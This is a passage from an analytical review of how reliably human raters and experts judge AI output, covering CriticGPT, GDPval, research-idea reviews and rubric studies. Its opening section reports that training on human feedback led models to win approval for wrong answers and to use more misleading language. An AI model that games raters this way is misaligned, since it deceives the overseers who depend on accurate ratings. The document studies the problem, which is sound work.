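The replication covered one of the two reading rewards and didn't include human raters, so it can't show whether the false-approval rate would still rise. Even if it did, raters might approve fewer wrong answers overall. A model that is right 72% of the time, with a false-approval rate of 65%, would produce about 18 wrong but approved answers per 100, compared with about 21 for a model that is right 49% of the time, with a rate of 41%.

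The programming result is sounder, although the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model. The experiment also used a stand-in for human feedback, so it is evidence of what happens when a reward resembles raters' shortcuts, not a direct test of training on their ratings.

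Both of Wen and colleagues' models had about 7 billion parameters and are now very old. A stronger model can earn approval by being right more often, as the newer one did in the replication, but it can also produce longer, more complicated work that takes more time to check. Using such old models could therefore have made the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern to the original paper's, using different measures. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, while misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers ("weasel words") increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. However, these results don't measure whether raters accepted more false answers.

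### Would more time be enough?

Professional code reviewers with far more time also miss many bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from OpenAI's rater pool to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, look things up and decline tasks. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

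To create gold labels, other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They also checked that an AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Although this selection worked against the AI, models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues blame the humans' shorter reviews first, then gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and finally the difficulty of the bugs.

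More time helps with the first of these problems only if reviewers use it to look for more faults, and it may not help someone who doesn't know how a library behaves. Nobody in this study reviewed the same code under different time limits, so it can't show how much the 50 minutes helped. In an eight-hour day, a rater can complete 48 ten-minute reviews but fewer than ten 50-minute ones.

### AI-written critiques

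McAleese and colleagues then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and comments on possible errors. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. A rater who reads this comment can confirm the error in seconds without having to find it first.

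Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer of both. They often deleted comments they disagreed with but less often added their own. A longer list of comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

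OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater scored "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the researchers don't report what share it flagged. If it flagged a quarter, answers with confirmed problems would make up 6% of the total. The critique may also have persuaded some contractors to accept faults that weren't serious. A better test would ask raters to review the same flagged answers with and without the critique, then have an expert settle the differences.

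CriticGPT itself learned from a reward model that predicted which critiques contractors would rank highest, so it could have learned to write impressive critiques instead of accurate ones. The inserted bugs reduced this risk by giving contractors a known fault to look for. Contractors agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse.

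The study did not test whether training a chatbot on the assisted ratings would improve it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Their code samples were also short, and a fault spread across many files would be harder for a critic to explain.

### When raters follow the assistant

An AI assistant adds little if raters accept whatever it tells them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to always defer to the AI.

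*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested AI suggestions on subjective labelling tasks with 410 raters. The suggestions didn't make raters faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the AI's. AI models scored significantly higher when evaluated against these labels. The tasks had several plausible answers, so the shift in labels doesn't prove that raters became less accurate. But a developer who evaluates a model against labels it helped produce will partly measure the model's influence on the raters.

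*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters judging whether statements were factual, a task with checkable answers. Raters with AI help did better than raters without it, but worse than the AI alone. Results were best when raters had AI help and the work was also divided between humans and the AI based on the AI's confidence.

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 70 statements where it is confident and 60% accurate on the other 30, while people are 75% accurate on all 100. The AI alone gets about 85 right. If people judge the 30 uncertain statements instead, the total rises to 89. But if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, handing 30 statements to people reduces the total to about 82.

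The same study tested debate, in which raters see AI-written arguments for both sides. Raters relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy was no better than the baseline.

Developers can also change how training uses the ratings. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a rater can probably judge each item. In a test with unreliable feedback, the adjusted formula produced reward models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. The method requires a good estimate of what the rater can judge, which is hardest to get when an answer looks convincing to everyone.

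### Untested proposals for better verdicts

The UK AI Security Institute treats many of these problems as open research questions. *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, lists eight questions about raters who know less than the model they are judging. The questions include whether to weight raters' verdicts by confidence, pool the verdicts, let raters discuss them, or give raters more time to reflect.

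Weighting raters' verdicts by their confidence could increase support for persuasive wrong answers. In the reading experiment, training led raters to accept more wrong answers with 100% confidence. If six of ten raters accept a false answer with 100% confidence and four reject it with 75% confidence, weighting raises support for the false answer from 60% to 67%. AISI also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. That seems more promising, but identifying them would require gold labels, preferably on answers as persuasive as the ones being judged.

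Majority voting on code reviews can discard bugs that raters find. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of finding a bug. A majority will find it only 16% of the time, but at least one rater will find it 83% of the time. A project could ask any rater who rejects a program to supply an input on which it fails, then run the program on that input and let a confirmed failure override the other four raters' approvals. This would help less if all five raters relied on the same easy tests.

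Discussion could help raters judge code, as it did with the tactical chess puzzles, if a rater who finds a failing input shows it to the others. It may help less with questions about a long story.

In its question about reflection, AISI notes that slower raters produce less training data. It suggests that the best policy is to decide quickly on very easy and very hard items and spend the time on those in between. It also asks whether raters can recognise which items those are. A polished wrong answer may make an item look easy.

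## Judging research ideas, professional work and fiction

Raters can't test a research proposal, a business plan or a short story the way they can run code, and experts in these fields have few agreed criteria for settling disputes. Developers can pay experts to judge such work, but experience may not make up for the lack of tests and agreed criteria.

### Research ideas that nobody has tried

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from people with ideas from a language model. Forty-nine language-processing researchers each proposed a new way of prompting a model, on one of seven topics such as safety or mathematics. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 candidates per topic and ranked them. For a third set of ideas, one author picked the best AI candidates by hand. Every proposal followed the same template, and a language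 model rewrote them all in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time.

Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each. They scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, using a form that defined the scales. The reviewers had chosen their topics, and 72 of the reviewers had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. So they knew the subject and the procedure, but they could not check whether an untested idea would work.

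Raters scored AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones (5.64 versus 4.84). Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two random halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. By the same measure, reviewers agreed 66.0% of the time in a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference and 71.9% on papers about language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024.

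The 56.1% is even weaker than it looks. The measure leaves out the middling ideas, which are the hardest to rank, and it uses only about 70 ideas at a time, so the result isn't clearly better than guessing.

The published spread of the scores also suggests that reviewers agreed little. Individual overall scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. Ideas had between two and three reviews on average, so their average scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.2 even if reviewers did not agree at all on which ideas were better. The actual figure was about 1.25, which implies a single-reviewer ICC of no more than about 0.1, close to the lowest of the psychiatrists' figures.

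Si and colleagues suggest that reviewers agree less about ideas because they can't see any experimental results. That is plausible, but the ideas may also have differed less in quality than conference submissions do. The AI system's ranking method gives some support for the second explanation. When the researchers rewrote conference papers as proposals, it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. On the study's own ideas, it matched the reviewers' average scores only 53.3% of the time. However, the system may have been trained on some of the conference papers, and the reviewers' scores are too noisy to be a good test of any judge.

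Despite this inconsistency, the reviews could still show that AI ideas seemed more novel, because the comparison pooled over 100 reviews for each group. The gap was nearly three times its standard error even when each idea counted only once. This doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to favour the AI ideas.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the first ratings by having people carry out the ideas. Forty-three researchers each chose their preferred topics and were randomly assigned an idea within them. People had written 19 of these ideas and the AI system had written 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and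 the code.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up lower, but with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance. The final difference is significant on some measures if each review is treated as a separate data point, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about the idea behind it.

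The first reviewers had often assumed a method would work. "This is pretty hard to predict," one wrote, before adding that successful experiments would make it a solid paper. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results and also noticed weak baselines, missing analyses and high computing costs that the first reviewers had hardly mentioned. One AI proposal relied partly on a dataset that turned out not to exist.

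A reviewer was excited that another AI proposal promised an analysis with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the proposal replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. The AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ideas when Si and colleagues left those six out, so these changes don't explain the main result.

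Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up had an average predicted effectiveness of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in the original study. The 19 human ideas were slightly below their original average (4.8, compared with 5.1). Since the first scores depended so much on luck, a second review would probably have moved both groups' scores back towards their original averages even if nobody had run an experiment. This could account for up to about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness, but for very little of the 1.0-point difference in novelty.

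The drop in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Reviewers may see more clearly from a finished paper how little a method differs from existing ones. Alternatively, disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. In the follow-up, overall scores correlated highly with every other score, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

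The first scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would do well. Correlations between first and later scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. These figures are imprecise because the groups were small, and random error in the first scores would have weakened any real relationship. With an ICC of about 0.1 and two or three reviews per idea, the first overall scores could not be expected to correlate above about 0.4 with any other measure, even if reviewers had looked for exactly the right qualities.

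The weak correlations therefore mostly confirm that the first ratings were unreliable. The AI group's average fell further, which is evidence of a systematic error, since independent mistakes would have affected both groups alike. A reward model trained on the first ratings would have learned to prefer the AI system's ideas. The later ratings are also opinions, but raters could base their effectiveness scores on experimental results.

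### Finished work from 44 occupations

In OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals judge finished work instead of plans. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. People with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own jobs. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then compared AI models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average.

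Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with them 65.7%. If only one of two graders called a tie, that counted as half an agreement, the same rule as in *How Far Can Camels Go?*.

Agreement was higher on weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to how easily experts could tell those models' work from a professional's. Chance also contributes, because two graders are more likely to agree by chance when one side usually wins. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who picked GPT-4o's work at that rate, but at random, would agree 78% of the time. At GPT-5's rate of 39%, they would agree 52% of the time.

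Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because the verdicts (loss, tie or win) have an order, but weighted kappa allows for that. If chance agreement averaged 55–60% across all the models, correcting the observed 70.8% for chance would give roughly 0.27–0.35, which is far from near-consensus.

The graders could sometimes guess whose work they were reading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work. If graders shared an opinion of AI writing, recognising it would have made them agree more without making them better judges of the work.

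When GPT-5 lost a comparison, the team asked other experts how bad its work was. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Many of the original comparisons were therefore close, and both pieces of work were usable.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the GDPval tasks to study how much energy AI systems consume. It used AI judges and gave no new figure for agreement between experts. Its main judge matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s in percentage terms. The study also combined wins and ties into one category, so its 72% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 65.7%.

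The experts' 70.8% agreement was measured on output from models released by 2025. If newer models start to win nearly every comparison, agreement will rise because graders will again choose the same side most of the time.

### Why finished work may be easier to judge

GDPval's 70.8% is not directly comparable with the 56.1% for research ideas, because the first figure compares individual verdicts on pairs of deliverables and the second compares groups of reviewers on the best and worst ideas. The gap between 56.1% for ideas and 71.9% for conference papers is better evidence that finished work is easier to judge, since Si and colleagues used the same measure for both, though the items and reviewers were different.

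There is good reason to expect a difference, because raters have to predict how a plan will turn out, while a deliverable already shows much of the result. In one GDPval task, an accountant prepares a profit and loss statement for a music tour. A grader can check whether the statement includes the right expenses and whether the totals add up. Given only a plan for preparing it, the grader would have to guess whether the accountant would get the sums right, and two graders could guess differently without either misreading the plan.

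GDPval's tasks were also more structured in other ways. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, and the graders had the same files as whoever did the work. The graders also spent over twice as long on each comparison as the reviewers spent on each idea. Any of these differences could have improved agreement, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from having a finished product.

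The most important faults can be hard to see even in finished work. A marketing plan may be complete and attractive, but nobody will know whether it works until customers respond. Graders in GDPval also considered style and layout. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two graders who had checked every number could still disagree about which model's work was better if they weighed appearance and accuracy differently.

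### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Fiction has less structure than any of these tasks, but it is useful for studying familiarity because anyone can read two short passages and say which they prefer. If trained writers and ordinary readers judge the same passages, differences between the texts can't explain why the groups disagree.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of creative-writing programmes and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers with similar training and ordinary readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

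When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers for quality and faithfulness to the author's style. Ordinary readers did not share this clear preference. The trained readers also agreed with one another more than the ordinary readers did.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. The trained readers now preferred the AI passages too, though by a smaller margin on quality than on style. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to the removal of clichés and other habits typical of AI writing. The trained readers therefore seem to have been reacting to features of the text that ordinary readers noticed or minded less, and not simply favoring human authors.

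Whether the trained readers were more accurate depends on what the developer wants. Recognising an author's style partly depends on knowledge, so someone who has read the author closely should do it better. It is harder to say who judges quality better, because writing programmes teach people to dislike clichés, and their graduates may agree because they learned the same taste. A developer who wants to please the general public has little reason to overrule the public's taste, but one who wants writing that specialists admire can't get it by hiring more ordinary readers.

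### Sixteen managers and ten decisions

Managerial advice may be as hard to judge as a research plan, since its results can take years to appear. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 practising managers to rate an AI model's advice on ten business decisions. In one scenario, a company has built an AI companion that eases loneliness but makes some users emotionally dependent. The company can expand aggressively, add safeguards and grow more slowly, or require medical oversight, and the model recommended the safeguards.

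The managers scored the advice on how well it respected the stated constraints, whether they agreed with it, how well it was justified, and how easy it was to act on. Each manager gave 40 scores from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two managers was only 0.158. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from −0.24 to 0.88, where a negative correlation means that one manager tended to give higher scores where the other gave lower ones.

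Like the psychiatrists' harm ratings, these scores varied little. The managers' averages were between 4.45 and 4.66 on all four criteria, so most scores must have been 4 or 5. The low figure shows that the managers couldn't rank the advice consistently, but they didn't necessarily disagree strongly about it.

An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare this with the typical correlation of 0.158 between two managers and conclude that the judge matches the group better than one expert matches another. But, as in *UltraFeedback*, a group's verdict is easier to match than one person's. If two managers typically correlate at 0.158, one manager's scores should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The AI judge still does better, but by much less than the published comparison suggests.

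The judge was also stricter than the managers, which the correlation does not show. The judge's average score was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58, and the judge came within one point of the managers' average only 57.5% of the time. A company that accepted any advice scoring at least 4 would accept much more if it used the managers' scores instead of the judge's.

Experts in the same study agreed much more on a more structured task. Before the main experiment, three management academics read 15 of the business tasks, classified each decision as strategic, tactical or operational, and identified the kinds of ambiguity the researchers had planted in it. They agreed 82.2% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.731, and were right 86.7% of the time on average.

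The academics and the 16 managers were different people, and kappa and rank correlation are on different scales, but the contrast is probably too large for the difference in scales to explain. The academics had definitions to apply and known answers to find, while each manager had to decide what good advice looks like. Rubrics could supply some definitions, but managers who want different things from a company would still disagree about which advice is good.

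### Experts who change their own scores

Experts may also lack a stable standard for judging business proposals. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored AI-generated proposals for products based on patents. Three were language-processing researchers and six worked in the IT industry. They judged the proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, customer need, market size and competitive advantage.

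About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Of the new scores, 37.5% were unchanged, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts' standards drift as they gain experience or reconsider their criteria.

The evidence for drift is weak. The paper doesn't give the number of scores compared, and the three percentages would fit a sample as small as eight, with three scores unchanged, three higher and two lower. Changes in both directions look more like random error than a standard moving one way. No score moved by more than one point, so the experts may have kept roughly the same opinion and hesitated between neighbouring numbers. Even so, a one-point change can reverse the order of two proposals with close scores.

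Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, then tested whether the descriptions helped a language model predict their scores. They fine-tuned the model using either an expert's background alone or the background and the stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores also reduced accuracy for seven of the nine.

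They conclude that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. This is reasonable, and the experts wrote their criteria after the original scoring, so they may have been rationalising. But the experiment used one small model from 2024 and one editing method, and either could have failed to use good criteria. A more direct test would give one expert's criteria to another and see if the second could reproduce the first one's scores.

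For separate qualities, the model predicted the exact score about 33–36% of the time for technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time for the other three. Lin and colleagues explain that a reader can judge the first three largely from the proposal, while the others need outside knowledge or value judgments. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because a proposal's own estimate may be wrong.

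The lowest accuracy was 4.1%, for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better on any scale with up to 24 levels, so the model must have favored scores that the experts rarely gave. It could have done so even if every expert had been perfectly consistent. The low accuracy is therefore better evidence about the model than about how reliably experts judge innovation.

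## Experiments that change the instructions or the raters' practice

Experts agreed more about finished professional work than about research ideas, but those studies also differed in their items, raters and time limits. To measure the effect of clearer instructions or more practice, researchers have to keep the items fixed and change only one thing. Few studies do this, but one compared single and paired ratings of the same chatbot replies, and the format hardly affected raters' overall agreement.

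### Scoring a summary clause by clause

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) changed the size of the unit that raters judge. A rater can give a long summary one score for faithfulness to its source, or judge each clause separately and combine the results. The team tested its guidelines on summaries from SQuALITY (stories) and PubMed (medical papers). When raters judged each clause, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

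Part of this improvement comes from random mistakes partly cancelling out. If a rater judges 20 clauses and makes a random mistake on one in ten, some mistakes raise the summary's overall score and others lower it, so the typical error in that score is only about 7 percentage points. A rater who gives a single overall score has no separate errors to cancel, and must also decide how many points to deduct for a false clause.

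Closer agreement between raters is more useful only if good and bad summaries still receive different scores. If the real differences between summaries have a standard deviation of 18.5, cutting the gap between raters from 18.5 to 6.8 raises the ICC from 0.50 to 0.88. But most clauses in a bad summary may be true, which would push all the scores towards the top. If that also reduces the standard deviation of the real differences to 6.8, the ICC stays at 0.50.

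Counting every clause equally also ignores how important each one is. A summary with one false clause in 20 scores 95%, whether that clause gets the colour of a coat wrong or names the wrong murderer. And raters who check clauses one at a time can't tell whether the summary leaves out the main point. Raters had the same problem when OpenAI split books into parts.

Checking every clause takes time, which is a drawback in a field that does little human evaluation. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries their models produced.

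### Rewriting a codebook

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested a revised codebook, a set of written rules for sorting texts into categories. The texts were political documents, but raters who apply a rubric to chatbot answers face similar problems of interpretation.

For one task, three coders classified 100 passages from American officials' discussions during Cold War crises as mainly about an adversary's politics, such as its will to keep fighting, or mainly about military matters. The coders were the paper's authors, all PhD students in political science, and they did not discuss difficult cases. They agreed on 64% of the passages, with an alpha of 0.27. When they classified the same passages again with a revised codebook, alpha rose to 0.64.

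However, the coders had already seen the passages, and one of the authors had written the new codebook, so practice may explain some of the increase. The two codebooks in the paper's appendix share most of their definitions and rules, but the revised one adds sample passages of each type, so the examples may have helped more than the rules.

A second test avoided the practice problem by randomly assigning each online worker one of the two codebooks. Ten workers applied the original and 12 applied the revision to the same 20 passages.

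| | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders, 100 passages | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Alpha among online workers, 20 passages | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Online workers' agreement rate with the coders | 60% | 66% |

The published figures imply that two workers using the original codebook would agree on about 54% of passages, and two using the revision on about 69%. Workers were randomly assigned to a codebook, so this is better evidence for the effect of instructions than the coders' larger gain is. But the groups were small, and the significance test did not account for chance differences between the workers in each group. If two of the ten workers with the original codebook had answered at random and everyone else had agreed at the higher rate, those two would account for nearly half of the gap.

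The revised codebook made workers agree more with one another, but their agreement with the coders rose by only 5.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The workers could still have become more accurate, because the coders' labels are not gold labels.

More detailed instructions can also be harder to follow. Most of the recent AI models in the study agreed with the coders more under the revised codebook, but two small ones agreed less.

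### How a rubric can miss a bad answer

A rubric can raise agreement by narrowing what raters look at. Suppose someone asks how to remove a red wine stain from a wool rug, and the rubric gives one point each for telling the user to blot the stain, naming a cleaning product, recommending a test on a hidden corner, and listing the steps in order. Raters who follow this rubric could agree on full marks for an answer that recommends chlorine bleach, which dissolves wool.

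Every rater who follows the rubric gives the answer 4 out of 4, so they all agree. If the raters gave an overall verdict instead, perhaps 70 of 100 would know about bleach and reject the answer, while the other 30 would approve it. Two raters would then agree only 58% of the time, but a majority of three would correctly reject the answer 78% of the time.

The developer could add a criterion about bleach, but the next answer might recommend boiling water, which shrinks wool. A broader criterion, such as "the advice won't damage the rug", would cover both. But raters would again need to know what damages wool, and those who don't would disagree with those who do. Broader criteria therefore cover more mistakes but are harder to agree on.

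Nakamura and colleagues describe the same trade-off in research on political texts. Keyword counts are easy to repeat but usually measure the intended concept poorly. They also warn that a rule such as "mark every unclear case as no" can raise agreement while lowering validity.

### Five criteria for feedback to students

A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee high agreement, even when the raters help to write it. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), three of its authors scored 360 feedback messages to students who had described what a piece of code does. Teaching assistants wrote 270 of the messages and OpenAI's o1 model wrote 90.

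The rubric had five criteria, each scored from 0 to 2 with a written description of every level. The raters first completed three calibration rounds. In each round, they scored 20 messages separately, then discussed their differences and refined the rubric.

| Criterion | Weighted kappa between pairs of raters | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't give away the answer | 0.67–0.75 | 77–80% |
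| Acknowledges what the student got right | 0.52–0.61 | 71–78% |
| Offers useful guidance | 0.52–0.60 | 79–83% |
| Identifies a mistake | 0.44–0.46 | 67–72% |
| Sounds conversational | 0.24–0.46 | 92–94% |

The kappas for conversational tone are low mostly because the scores varied little, with nearly every message receiving a 2. The lower agreement on identifying mistakes is more informative. Raters had to decide whether a mistake was important and whether the message described it clearly enough, whereas they could check whether a message gave away the answer by comparing it with a sample answer. The paper doesn't report agreement before calibration, so it is unclear how much the three rounds helped.

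Chen and colleagues considered a four-point scale but found they couldn't reliably distinguish that many levels. They used three levels instead, which made scoring more manageable but meant that messages that differed slightly in quality could receive the same score.

A message can also have a high total score despite a serious fault. The team found that messages with totals of 8 to 10 were generally acceptable, but that a 0 on any criterion made a message unacceptable. A message that gives away the answer can score 0 on that criterion and 2 on the other four, for a total of 8. All three raters could therefore agree on a high total for an unacceptable message. Failing any message with a 0 would fix this without changing the individual scores.

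### Trained raters and yes-or-no questions

Raters also agreed poorly on many of the criteria in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026). The study used 631 answers that German university students had written after searching the web. Economics student assistants scored answers to four economics questions, and doctoral students in medicine scored answers to four medical ones. Two to five raters scored each answer, and all of them had first received explanations of the criteria, done a trial rating and discussed the results.

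Only 5 of 31 economics criteria reached tentatively acceptable agreement (an alpha of about 0.67), compared with 32 of 72 in medicine. Three of the five were about whether the student had made a serious attempt and the other two were composite scores, so no individual criterion for the content or reasoning of an economics answer reached the threshold.

Most of the criteria were yes-or-no questions, but some left much more to the rater than others:

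| What the rater had to decide | Range of alpha |
|---|---|
| Economics: does the answer reach a clear conclusion? | 0.04–0.54 |
| Economics: does it contain coherent economic argument? | 0.17–0.36 |
| Medicine: does it identify the most likely diagnosis? | 0.12–0.70 |
| Medicine: does it mention a particular treatment for a spider bite? | 0.59–0.93 |

With a yes-or-no format, raters have to decide for themselves how clear a conclusion must be. On a question about nudging people to save energy, one rater judged conclusions differently from the others, which largely explains why alpha was only 0.04. The spider-bite treatments were easier to look for, but a rater could give credit for each one without judging whether the treatment plan made sense as a whole. Different people rated the two subjects, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap in agreement.

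Even the count of 32 medical criteria is too high. For three of them, every rater seems to have given every answer the same mark, so they couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The scoring rules also raised agreement on other criteria, because when a rater decided that a student had not made a serious attempt, every other criterion automatically received its lowest score. Raters who agreed that a few answers were blank or off-topic therefore also agreed on every other criterion for those answers.

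The composite scores had higher alphas, from 0.57 to 0.75. Each composite is an average of the criteria, so some disagreements cancel. On the nudging question, six criteria with an average alpha of 0.31 produced a composite with an alpha of 0.65. Baumartz and colleagues take the higher alphas as a sign that raters agree more on a holistic assessment, but no rater gave an overall score. Two raters could give an answer the same composite score for different reasons, and a developer who wanted to know what was wrong with the answer would have to look at the less reliable criteria.

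The raters didn't score the answers without the rubric, so the study can't show whether the rubric helped. But the rubric and some training were not enough to make their judgments reliable for every quality, much as HealthBench's physicians still disagreed about yes-or-no criteria.

### Coders and online workers on easy and hard texts

Nakamura and colleagues also kept the texts and instructions fixed while changing the raters. They compared their three coders, who knew the general subject but had no training on the codebooks, with online workers and five specialists who had PhDs in political science. For each of two tasks, one on climate change as a security issue and one on fiscal policy, everyone classified the same 20 texts. Half were easy texts, on which 10 AI models had agreed most, and half were hard texts, on which the models had agreed least.

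| Agreement rate | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 93% | 60% |
| Coders with each other | 93% | 60% |
| Online workers with each other | 60% | 66% |
| Coders with specialists | 90% | 56% |
| Online workers with specialists | 68% | 66% |

On easy texts, the coders agreed as often as the specialists and far more often than the online workers. If errors were independent, the workers' 60% agreement would mean that each was right about 73% of the time, compared with 96% for each coder. Specialist knowledge seems to have added little for people who already knew something about politics and read carefully.

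The online workers differed from the coders in motivation as well as knowledge, so it is harder to tell what they lacked. Among the 165 workers in the full study, those with more education or an interest in political news agreed with the coders slightly more, but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for each worker's task. Workers who took longer did no better.

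On hard texts, the coders and specialists lost their advantage. The workers even agreed with the specialists more often than the coders did, but this could be chance because there were only 20 hard texts. Specialists can't settle cases that the codebook leaves open, though a better rule might settle them.

How much expertise appears to help therefore depends on the mix of easy and borderline texts. If 80% of a project's texts were easy and these rates applied, two coders would agree on 87% of texts and two online workers on 61%. If only 20% were easy, the figures would be 67% and 65%. A project that tested expertise mainly on borderline texts could wrongly conclude that it makes no difference.

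### Practice and feedback over a year

Researchers at IBM followed two groups of workers for about a year in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025). The workers wrote test conversations with a chatbot that looks up passages before answering. They had to ask difficult questions, mark the relevant passages, and correct the chatbot's answers. This is harder than choosing between two answers. Most of the evidence concerns the quality of the workers' writing rather than the reliability of their ratings.

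Seven internal workers could message the researchers directly or meet them on video calls. Forty external workers received feedback only through a representative of the company that employed them. After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their conversations were too easy for the chatbot.

| Average per conversation | Internal, pilot | Internal, later | External, pilot | External, later |
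|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Corrected answers | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

The two groups started at a similar level, so differences in initial skill probably don't explain all of the later gap. Much of it arose because the internal group had longer conversations. The internal workers used about 2.3 different passages per turn, and the external workers used 1.7.

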